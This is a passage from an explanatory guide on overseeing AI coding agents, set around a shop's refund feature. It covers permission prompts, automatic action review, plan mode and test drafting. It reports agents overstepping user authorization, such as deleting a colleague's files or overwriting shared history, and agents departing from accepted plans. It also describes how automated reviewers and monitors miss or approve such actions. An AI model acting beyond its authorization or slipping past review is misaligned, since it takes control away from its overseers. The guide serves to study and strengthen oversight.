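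The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while automatic review blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The block rate of automatic review stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that automatic review blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that automatic review allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

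| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and automatic review, together they would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than automatic review would have stopped alone.

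The gain is small partly because the testers did worse on the commands that automatic review missed. They refused only six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the automatic review's, they would have caught about 16. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

To apply the formula for when a check pays for itself, suppose, with invented figures, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that answering a prompt takes ten seconds of an $80-an-hour developer's time, or about 22 cents. With no other check in place, asking a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions is worthwhile if such an action would cost more than about $1,600. If automatic review has already removed 89% of the dangerous actions and the person catches 5% of the rest, the break-even loss rises to about $39,000.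 Some actions could do that much damage, but they should get a better check than a ten-second look by a person.

The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned it and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer guarding her own customer records might well do better than 13.6%. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% is weak evidence about unclear cases. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the planted prompt, so the drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between long and short sessions. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that developers' greater care with their own code could explain only part of it.

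Anthropic's other comparison is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But people may choose manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic's documentation suggests they should, and that alone could produce a difference.

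### What developers report

Wu and colleagues, working outside the companies, collected 583 survey submissions in August and September 2026 and kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. Of the 105 careful code reviewers, 64 (61%) often approved some type of action without close review. Among everyone else, 65 of 97 (67%) did so, a difference that could be due to chance. How carefully a colleague reads code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they answer approval prompts.

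Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is reasonable, so the 61% isn't a failure rate. But 21% of respondents often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files without close review, which is harder to excuse. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but it gives no reason to think a warning email would make developers review more closely. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful with several of the riskiest kinds of action, including destructive commands, perhaps because a diff gives them something specific to check.

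Developers want agents to have a more limited role than they give them in practice. About 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. They gave agents the most freedom in testing, where 53% reported high autonomy, and the least in planning, at 34%. This ordering makes sense because a bad plan can spoil all the work built on it, while a bad test is easy to throw away.

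When the researchers asked respondents what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, 66% of responses mentioned reliability, but 59% also asked for agents that work within limits, show what they are doing, or limit their mistakes to ones people can undo. Better prompts would help agents show what they are doing. Keeping agents within limits and making their mistakes reversible mostly depend on credentials, sandboxes and backups.

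### Automatic action review

At Anthropic, automatic action review works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower stage, where the model reasons before deciding. The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so it judges the action rather than the agent's argument for it. File reads and project edits mostly skip the review.

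Codex uses a separate agent as the reviewer and consults it only when an action needs approval, usually because the action would cross the sandbox boundary. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, this agent also receives the output of earlier commands. An approval doesn't expand the sandbox, so the next request to leave it needs its own review.

A refusal doesn't end the task in Claude Code or Codex, because the agent can look for a safer way to continue or ask the user. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. These limits matter because an agent that keeps asking has many chances to get an action approved by mistake.

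Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode and went to automatic review instead.
- Of those 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

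Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, mostly because the sandbox made approval unnecessary for 93% of the actions. The exact ratios depend on the task and the settings, and we can't tell from the snapshot how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

That requires tests with known answers. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of invented cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of the same kind and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated a vague request as giving more permission than it did. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorize an agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

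*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization went through.

A later independent study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests a remedy. It tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks with similarly vague requests. Their LLM-based permission reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. A person who had seen only the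 request might have approved many of them too.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request. One rule, for example, allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and a named component. They gave the same reviewers the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, vague request | With the scope written down | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | With the scope written down |
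|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although a stricter check normally blocks more good actions. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope written down in the requests, they also stopped proposing out-of-scope actions.

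These results are a best case because the researchers took complete scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, and a busy developer will leave things out. Even with complete statements, Codex's reviewer in one run approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorized but only medium risk, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A limit that must always hold should therefore be enforced by a deny rule or by withholding the credential, with the written scope as a supplement.

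### A policy for the refund work

The shop can write its policy in ordinary sentences before anyone opens a settings file. Each sentence should have something that enforces it.

| Policy | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the payment provider's test key. Only the owner and the live shop have the live key. | The live key is not on any machine the agent uses |
| The agent works in the shop's project folder, with a database of invented orders. | Sandbox; no password for the live database |
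| It may connect to the payment provider and to the site that supplies the project's packages. A developer approves any other address. | The sandbox's network list |
| It may run the tests, read pull requests and open new ones without asking. | Narrow allow rules |
| It asks a developer before adding a package that the project doesn't already use. | An ask rule |
| It may not push to the main branch, merge, deploy or change the live database. | Deny rules, branch protection and missing credentials |
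| Automatic review decides any other request, and the agent may not argue with a refusal. | Auto mode, with its limit on repeated refusals |
| Only the owner can change this policy. | Settings that the agent and the developers can't edit |

The request should state the scope: "Change only the refund screen, the refunds table and the payment link. Leave existing orders, discounts and customer accounts alone." This takes a minute to write and, based on the evidence from Yang and colleagues, may help more than a stronger reviewing model.

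A mistake in a settings file can leave the agent with no limit, so the team should test each limit before relying on it. A developer can ask the agent to open a dummy secrets file or push a blank line to a protected branch of a practice project, and check that the attempt fails. Codex has a command that shows what happens to a program inside the sandbox.

Under this policy, the agent should rarely interrupt anyone. It can write and test the whole refund feature in the sandbox. The remaining prompts are about new packages or unfamiliar addresses, which a developer can check in a minute or two.

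### Approvals that should stay with people

Anthropic makes the strongest case for replacing prompts with automatic review, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. These positions are compatible because the 1,053 testers were answering one prompt among dozens in the middle of other work. None of them had half an hour to consider a single database change with a description of its effects, so the 13.6% figure is little evidence of how well a person would review a change that way.

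It isn't evidence that the person would do well, either. The five tests provide the better argument for leaving some approvals to people. A reviewing model might correctly classify a deployment command as matching the request, but it has no way to detect that the owner is away this week, and it can't be held accountable to a customer whose refund went missing.

By those tests, people already keep control of the release, changes to the live order records and the live payment key. The policy also requires approval to give the agent any new permission or make an exception to the policy. The whole job might need ten such approvals, few enough for somebody to take each one seriously. They shouldn't appear as pop-ups between requests to run a test. The agent can prepare the exact command, a list of what it will change and the steps for undoing it, for a named person to review when they have time.

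The approval should also be specific. Claude Code's automatic review requires this for many of the actions it blocks. For example, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite shared history) doesn't lift the block, because the user must also name the branch. People can apply the same standard to each other, with the owner approving "add the refunds table to the live database tonight, after the backup" rather than "go ahead with the database stuff". Once the release or the change to the live database is approved, the developer should run the command personally, since the agent doesn't have the password.

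## Having the agent draft a plan

With its limits in place, the shop's agent should write a plan before it writes any refund code for a job this size. A wrong idea in a plan can be fixed by changing a sentence, but fixing it might take a day once the agent has built it into a dozen files. People also already make most of their decisions during planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically decided most of what to do, while Claude decided most of how to do it.

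### How plan mode works

The procedure is much the same in every tool that has a plan mode:

1. The agent investigates without editing the program.
2. It writes a plan, usually as a plain text file, and asks about anything the code can't settle.
3. A person questions the plan, then edits it directly or sends it back for revision, as often as necessary.
4. The person accepts the plan, which authorises the agent to start work.

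In Claude Code, accepting a plan also sets the permission mode for the work that follows. The developer can accept the plan and continue in auto mode, accept it but approve each edit by hand, or keep planning. A developer who has thought hard about the plan may barely notice that they are also choosing a permission mode. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the agent will probably decide for itself whatever the plan leaves open.

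Plan mode does not always stop an agent from changing files. If someone starts Claude Code with the option to bypass permissions, plan mode no longer blocks edits, and the first choice on the acceptance screen switches off further prompts. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for another coding agent, warns that plan mode blocks the agent's editing tools but that the agent can still write to files through the command line. Plan mode also doesn't stop helper agents from editing. If nothing may change during planning, the team should run the agent in a read-only sandbox.

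### When to skip the plan

OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends planning first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. xAI recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for renames or obvious bug fixes. Anthropic has the handiest test, which is to skip the plan if you could describe the diff in one sentence.

The one-sentence test measures how complicated a change is, not how much it matters. "Change the refund period to 14 days" needs no plan, but it is still the owner's decision.

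Before building WAYPOINT, Felder and colleagues interviewed 10 software practitioners, who mostly sent small changes straight to the agent and planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. One had tried working without plans and ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review".

A plan is unnecessary when nothing in it could change what the developer does next. If she would accept any plausible plan for a 20-line patch because she will read every line anyway, the plan only adds a step. Asking for too many plans can also lead developers to approve the important ones without reading them carefully. Another interviewee said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The shop should ask for a plan for the refunds table, the refund screen and the payment link, and let the agent reword the help page without one.

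### What a reviewable plan contains

An ordinary plan is mostly a list of steps and files, which tells the agent what to do but gives the reviewer little basis for judging the plan. A plan can read well and still miss constraints that are hard to find or unwritten. One interviewee's agent proposed a dependency that could never have worked because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee pointed out that some constraints exist only "in someone's head".

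WAYPOINT, an extension for the VS Code editor, therefore has the agent write plans in a fixed format, which the developer can comment on line by line. It includes:

- the expected result, and what the plan deliberately leaves out
- what the agent inspected, and what it could not reach
- the assumptions the plan depends on, each with its evidence
- the main decisions, with the reasons for them and the alternatives the agent rejected
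- acceptance criteria, each marked for a machine or a person to check

The assumptions in the plan probably deserve the most attention. WAYPOINT separates what the agent saw in the code, what it took from a named outside source, what it will test later, and what it merely asserts. In the plan, the agent has to name the file for anything it saw in the code and state what happens if a bare assertion is false. All four look alike in ordinary prose, where "Orders store the payment number" could be based on the database definition or on how most shops work.

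A machine-checked criterion specifies the command to run and the expected result. Human-judged criteria cover what no automatic test can reliably settle, such as whether a screen is easy to use, and the agent is not allowed to mark these as met. In the experiment described below, 49 of the 210 criteria in WAYPOINT plans were human-judged.

The rejected alternatives in a plan show the reviewer that there was a choice. A reviewer who reads only "Create a refunds table" may think that is the only option, even though the agent also considered adding columns to the orders table.

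All this makes the plan longer, so WAYPOINT collapses the details that only the agent needs. It also tells the agent to reread its finished draft for unstated assumptions. A team can get much of the same benefit from any agent by including these headings and that instruction in its request, though without the line-by-line comments.

### A refund plan with a false assumption

Here is a first draft the shop's agent might produce in this format.

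| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Result | Customers can request a refund under the owner's rule and get the money back on their card. |
| Out of scope | Changes to existing orders, discounts or customer accounts |
| Not inspected | The live database; the payment provider's documentation, which is outside the sandbox's network list |
| Assumption 1 | Each order stores the provider's payment number. Evidence: the orders table and the checkout code. |
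| Assumption 2 | The test key can issue refunds. Evidence: none yet; step 3 will test it. |
| Decision | Record refunds in their own table. Rejected: new columns in the orders table, because the rest of the shop reads from it. |
| Step 1 | Create the refunds table. |
| Step 2 | Build the refund screen and check each request against the owner's rule. |
| Step 3 | Send the refund to the payment provider. When the provider accepts it, mark the refund as paid and email the customer. |
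| Machine-checked | The shop refuses a request made after the refund period. A test refund ends up marked as paid. |
| Human-judged | The screen is easy to use on a phone. The owner approves any promise in the email. |

Both of the listed assumptions are true, but step 3 depends on an unlisted one that is false, so a developer who checks only the list will accept the plan.

To find it, she goes through the steps and asks what would have to be true for each one to work. Step 3 works only if the customer is certain to get the money once the provider has accepted the refund. The plan doesn't list that assumption, so she asks the agent where it came from. The agent answers that it followed the checkout code, which treats a card payment as final once the provider accepts it. That code is good evidence about payments, but it doesn't show that an accepted refund will reach the customer.

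Because of the "not inspected" line, she opens the provider's documentation and reads that an accepted refund can stay pending for days and then fail, for instance because the customer has closed the account. Under the first draft, the shop would have marked such a refund as paid and told the customer so. The planned test wouldn't have caught the mistake, because refunds to the provider's ordinary test card succeed immediately.

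She sends the plan back with a comment on step 3. In the second draft, a refund starts as pending and becomes paid or failed only when the provider reports the outcome. A new machine-checked criterion requires that a simulated failure mark the refund as failed and alert a developer. The plan also lists a new question for the owner about how to pay back someone whose card no longer works.

The agent had missed the error on its reread, but the list of assumptions helped her see the gap. The list of uninspected sources then showed her what to read to check her vague suspicion, which took five minutes.

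### WAYPOINT against ordinary plan mode

Felder and colleagues tested the format with 16 developers, most of whom had five years of experience or less. Each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users reorder bookmarks in a list by hand. Every developer used WAYPOINT for one feature and ordinary plan mode for the other, and the order varied. Half worked with Claude Code and half with Codex.

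The developers stopped once they had accepted a plan. The researchers then had agents implement all 32 plans with nobody intervening.

| | Ordinary plan mode | WAYPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate requests and comments from developers | 54 | 83 |
| – about tests, criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| – about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
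| – about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Accepted commitments that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average test cases added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Average implementation time | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average implementation cost | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Review took more than twice as long with WAYPOINT as with ordinary plan mode, although developers asked for 21 revision rounds in each condition. Some of that time went to the agent's own revisions. Requests about verification rose from 11% of the total with ordinary plan mode to 24% with WAYPOINT, so the increase isn't just a result of people saying more. With ordinary plan mode, developers spent more of their effort making the plan readable.

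The value of the extra ten minutes depends on what they prevent. One interviewee said that reading a plan section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. If preventing such problems were the only benefit, the longer review would have to prevent one in about every three plans to save as much time as it takes. For a refund system, where a misunderstanding could cost thousands of dollars, the longer review is worthwhile even if it prevents problems much less often.

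A commitment here is something a developer asked for that made it into the accepted plan and that the researchers could check in the result. Agents followed 94% of commitments with WAYPOINT and 61% with ordinary plan mode. But WAYPOINT also instructs the agent to work through the criteria during implementation and attach evidence for each. Six of the seven commitments that agents dropped under ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages, which that instruction would help with. The gap may therefore owe as much to how the agent carried out the plan as to how the developer reviewed it. The sample was also only 51 commitments, several of them from the same sessions, and Felder and colleagues present the counts as description rather than as a statistical test.

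All 32 implementations passed every test the researchers had written for the two features. But one of them stopped after the server-side work, without the planned web and mobile changes, and failed type checking, an automatic check that the pieces of a program fit together. The tests covered only the server and the database, so they couldn't detect a missing screen. Comparing the code with the accepted plan could reveal the omission, because the plan listed the screens.

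The researchers also ran 16 implementations without a plan, and those also passed every test. On clear, medium-sized tickets like these, a strong agent may not need a plan to meet the requirements. The benefit of planning came from what the developers added, such as a 30-day limit on the trash folder with a countdown for each bookmark. A plan should help more with the refund request, which is less clear than either ticket, but this experiment can't confirm that.

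### Confidence without understanding

Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a WAYPOINT plan on its own than an ordinary plan, rating their willingness 3.9 versus 3.4 on a five-point scale. After trying both, 15 of the 16 developers said WAYPOINT gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly between the two.

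The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the codebase rather than the plan, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The developers also never saw the finished code, so nobody knows whether their extra confidence was justified. Still, a well-organised plan could make people feel they understand a change when they don't, and Felder and colleagues cite earlier research in which plausible plans led people to trust an agent more than they should have. A simple precaution is for the developer to explain the refund plan to the owner without looking at it, and to hold off accepting it if she can't say what happens to a failed refund.

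Six of the 10 interviewees skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. This was often reasonable, because they could undo the change or expected to check the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line.

But another interviewee barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the change in the plan. Either habit is defensible, as long as one of the two reviews is careful. On a team, the person who approves the plan may be counting on a careful code review, while the code reviewer assumes that somebody has already thought the change through. The shop should decide in advance which questions each reviewer has to answer. For refunds, the plan reviewer should settle what happens to the money in each case, and the code reviewer can then focus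 on whether the patch does that.

### Approval rates at Atlassian

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, put plan approval into everyday use in 2024 with a tool called HULA. An engineer picked a Jira issue, and the agent proposed which files to change and how. The engineer could edit the plan or ask for another, and the agent wrote code only after the engineer approved it. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, followed 663 issues over about two months:

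| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced one | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved it | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged it | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the issue. The approval rate can be higher than the survey figure because engineers could correct a plan before approving it and the survey asked about their experience in general. But engineers often seem to have approved plans mainly to see what the agent would do. That was reasonable at Atlassian, since the agent could only produce a draft that the engineer was free to discard. Approval has greater consequences in a tool where it also starts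 hours of unsupervised work.

HULA ran on GPT-4, so its success rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The tool had about 900 merged pull requests by the time Atlassian published a later post, *Introducing HULA*. The warning about approval rates is still useful, and it applies to rejection rates too. Anthropic found that people rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which could mean that they read plans more carefully, or only that more of the plans are bad.

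HULA's results also show how much a plan depends on the request. In tests without human help, it found 86% of the files that needed changing on a public set of problems, but only 30% on Atlassian's own issues. The public problems had descriptions about four times as long. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues caution that Atlassian's code was also more varied, with more than 10 programming languages compared with one in the public set, so longer descriptions wouldn't have closed the whole gap. Still, the description is what a team can most easily improve.

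### An accepted plan does not bind the agent

Once the developer accepts the refund plan, it becomes one more piece of text for the agent to take into account. In the WAYPOINT experiment, one accepted plan specified how to set a list's sort order and explicitly ruled out another method, but the agent used the other method anyway. Under ordinary plan mode, a developer asked the agent not to change 83 places in the code one by one, and the accepted plan introduced a shared component to avoid doing so. The agent built the component, connected it in one place, and then edited the other places individually across 34 files.

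*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a larger scale, analysing 21,120 runs (16,991 in the version that Felder and colleagues cite) in which a research agent tried to fix real bugs using one of four models. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch it, and check the patch. The researchers then removed the plan, cut or added steps, changed their order, or repeated the plan as the agent worked.

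All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Overall, though, an incomplete plan hurt performance more than having no plan. The size of the effect varied a lot, and some of the worst results came from DeepSeek-R1, which began writing malformed commands in 349 of its runs when the researchers removed the step for reproducing the bug. That looks more like a quirk of the model than evidence about planning.

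Even the standard plan sometimes made results worse. The agent fixed a few bugs only when it worked without the plan. When it followed the plan, it wrote a test to reproduce the bug, got the test wrong, and then kept changing the patch to pass it. A false assumption in the refund plan could do similar harm. The agent might otherwise have discovered how refunds work, but a plan that states they are final on acceptance gives it a reason not to check.

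The agents also departed from instructions that conflicted with how they usually worked. One model, told to write the patch before the test that reproduces the bug, usually wrote the test first. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, perhaps because error messages and file contents bury the original instructions during a long run.

These were general working instructions that nobody had reviewed for the particular bug, and the models are older than those the shop would use. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much a reviewed refund plan would help. It is better evidence that a team can't treat an accepted plan as a guarantee and that a poor plan can do harm.

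The shop can make departures from the plan easier to spot. Anthropic recommends saving the accepted plan with the code, so that people and agents can check later work against it. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes agents that compare each pull request with the original plan before a person reviews it. The shop's agent should reread the plan before each step and write down anything it does differently.

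Some departures from the plan will be improvements, because the agent learns things while coding that nobody knew during planning. If the refunds table needs an extra column for the provider's error message, the agent can add it and make a note. If it has to alter the orders table, it should stop and ask, because the developer accepted a plan that left existing orders alone.

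## Having the agent draft tests

Once the developer has accepted the refund plan, the agent can turn its machine-checked criteria into tests before anybody writes the feature. This is probably the safest drafting job to delegate. A new test seldom changes what customers see, because the live shop doesn't run it. The agent can run it in the sandbox and learn within seconds whether it works. Tests are also tedious to write by hand, since one refund rule may need a dozen nearly identical cases.

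A wrong test can be worse than no test, because it passes while the program is broken and then fails when somebody fixes it. So a person has to supply or confirm the expected results, even if the agent writes all the test code.

### The oracle problem

A test's oracle is the part that decides whether the result is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable one. Mughal and Bilal (2026) illustrate the problem in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can run it on 1900 and see that it returns "no", but to know that this is correct, the tester needs the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

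An agent drafting tests can look up the leap-year rule, but only the shop's owner can tell it whether sale items are refundable. If nobody does, the agent may still take an expected answer from what the code does now, an earlier version of the code, or its general knowledge of how shops work. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of model-written or model-judged oracles, which determine whether a program's output is correct. Just over half of the oracles worked without any written description of what the program should do.

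A finished test looks the same wherever its expected answer came from, so Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what you would point to if someone challenged the test's result. For the refund period, "the owner's rule" is a good answer and "the refund code" is not, because the refund code is what the test is checking.

### Three jobs for a test

People ask agents for tests for three different reasons, and each needs something different from a person.

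| Job | What a good test does | What the person supplies or confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Record what existing code does | Passes now, and fails if a later change alters the behaviour | That the present behaviour is what the shop wants |
| Reproduce a reported bug | Fails before the fix and passes after it | What should have happened, and that the test fails for the reported reason |
| Turn a written requirement into checks | Passes only if the program follows the requirement | The requirement, and a decision wherever it has two readings |

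The agent needs the least help with tests that record existing behaviour. Before the refund work begins, it can write tests that capture how the shop calculates order totals today, so that the team finds out if the refund patch changes them by accident. These tests catch later mistakes but not existing bugs. To look for those, a developer can ask the agent for a plain list of the recorded behaviours and check for any that surprise her, without reading all the test code.

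A test for a reported bug must fail on the unfixed code, but it can also fail because the agent set it up badly. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) catalogues how such model-written tests go wrong. Some check for the wrong answer, so they fail even on a correctly fixed program. Others pass both before and after the fix, often because they omit the boundary value or combination of inputs that triggers the bug. Running the test on both versions reveals either problem, if the fix is correct.

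Agents can draft tests well when they have good information about the bug. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2% for the projects' existing human-written tests. However, the model had context for the code in question, while the people had written general-purpose tests. The result is therefore stronger evidence that knowing where to look helps than that models write better tests than people.

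Turning a requirement into tests takes the most judgement, because ordinary sentences are ambiguous. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends writing tests that distinguish between competing readings of a requirement, and asking a person about any ambiguity that remains. Suppose the owner writes "refunds within 30 days". A customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 4 March and asks for a refund on 1 April. The request comes 31 days after the order but only 28 days after delivery. The agent can ask the owner whether this customer should get a refund, and the owner can answer in ten seconds without seeing any code.

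### The refund on day 30

Suppose the owner decides to allow refunds up to and including day 30 after delivery. The code accepts a request only if the number of days is *less than* 30, so it wrongly rejects requests made on day 30. One agent drafts tests from the code, and another drafts them from the owner's rule.

| Days since delivery | What the code does | Test drafted from the code | Test drafted from the rule |
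|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Accepts | Expects "accept" and passes | Expects "accept" and passes |
| 30 | Refuses | Expects "refuse" and passes | Expects "accept" and **fails** |
| 31 | Refuses | Expects "refuse" and passes | Expects "refuse" and passes |

The tests drafted from the code all pass and preserve the error. A developer who later corrects the comparison will see the day-30 test fail and may think she has broken something. The tests drafted from the rule expose the error the first time anyone runs them.

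Coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Both sets run every line of the refund check, so both have 100% coverage. Coverage helps find code that no test runs, but it can't show whether the expected answers are right. Full coverage doesn't require a test at the boundary, either. Tests for day 10 and day 45 alone would also run every line here, and they would pass whether or not day 30 counts.

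Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured how often buggy code leads models to write tests that confirm the bug, in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*. They had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty pieces of real Java programs and ran each test on both the faulty and corrected versions. A test confirms the bug if it passes only on the faulty version, and exposes it if it passes only on the corrected one.

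| What the model saw | Tests that confirmed the bug | Tests that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A description of the intended behaviour, without the code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| The description and the faulty code | 3.80% | 3.17% |

The percentages are low because most tests never reach the input that triggers the bug. Still, a model that saw the faulty code was more likely to write tests that treated the faulty behavior as correct than tests that exposed the bug. Nobody looking for a bug has the corrected code yet, so the most useful comparison is between the first row and the third. A model wrote the description by reading the faulty code and inferring what it was probably meant to do. Tests written from that description alone exposed the bug more often, but adding the description while leaving the code in view hardly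 helped.

Even without the code, the average model exposed the bug in only 73 of the 318 cases. The shop should do better, because its owner has written the rule down and the agent doesn't have to guess it. The models in the study, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, are also much less capable than current models. But more capable models may still have the problem, since the models that were best at exposing bugs when given correct code also tended to confirm the most bugs when given faulty code. This may be because they interpret the code more precisely.

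### Mutation testing

A more demanding way to judge a set of tests is to break the program on purpose and see whether any tests fail. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, and plants one small fault in each. The tests have detected a mutant if at least one of them fails on it.

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (mutants planted − equivalent mutants)

Suppose the tool plants ten faults in the refund code. One changes 30 days to 31, one refunds the price before the discount, and one lets a customer claim the same refund twice. If the tests detect seven of the ten, the score is 70%. But one of the three survivors may be an equivalent mutant, which has different text from the original program but behaves identically. No test could detect it, so it is left out of the count and the score becomes 7 ÷ 9, or 78%. The survivors are more useful than the score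 because the team can see which tests to add, such as one for the double refund if that fault survived.

Mutation testing is more than fifty years old, but large companies have struggled to use it. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) attributes this to the huge number of mutants that older tools produce, many of them unlike any mistake a programmer would make. Language models can plant fewer, more realistic faults.

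Mutation testing doesn't solve the oracle problem, as the day-30 error shows. A tool working on the faulty code might well change "less than 30" to "at most 30", which is the correct rule. The test drafted from the code checks for a refusal on day 30, so it fails on this mutant. The tool counts that failure as a detected fault and gives the test a higher score, even though the mutant is correct and the test is wrong.

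The test drafted from the rule would get no score, because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original program. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) points out that this requirement excludes the tests that expose an existing bug. In the study of 101,123 model-written tests, coverage and mutation scores were informative for comparing models when the code was already correct and the aim was to catch later mistakes, but coverage was unreliable when the code might already be wrong. The shop should therefore get the tests drafted from the rule to pass before using mutation testing to look for gaps.

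### Meta's tests, from 2024 to 2026

The largest body of industrial evidence comes from Meta. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that added tests to existing ones. In a trial on parts of Instagram, 75% of the new tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. The tool kept only tests that met all three conditions, and engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations. It discarded every failing test because it couldn't tell a bug from a wrong expectation, so the tests it kept could record what the code did but not reveal bugs already in it.

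Meta then turned to mutation testing. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in late 2024 in which a model planted privacy faults and then wrote tests to detect them. From 10,795 classes (units of program code), it produced 571 tests that each caught a fault that existing tests had missed. Nearly half (277) added no line coverage, so the earlier tool would have discarded them.

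Engineers accepted 140 of the 191 tests they reviewed, again 73%. They accepted 90 out of 100 at Messenger but only 50 out of 91 at WhatsApp, and Foster and colleagues suggest team culture may explain the difference. The engineers thought just 36% of the tests related to privacy, but they accepted many of the others for covering an awkward case or untested code. Acceptance therefore shows that engineers found a test worth having, but it is weaker evidence that the expected answer was right, particularly as the method assumes the existing code is correct.

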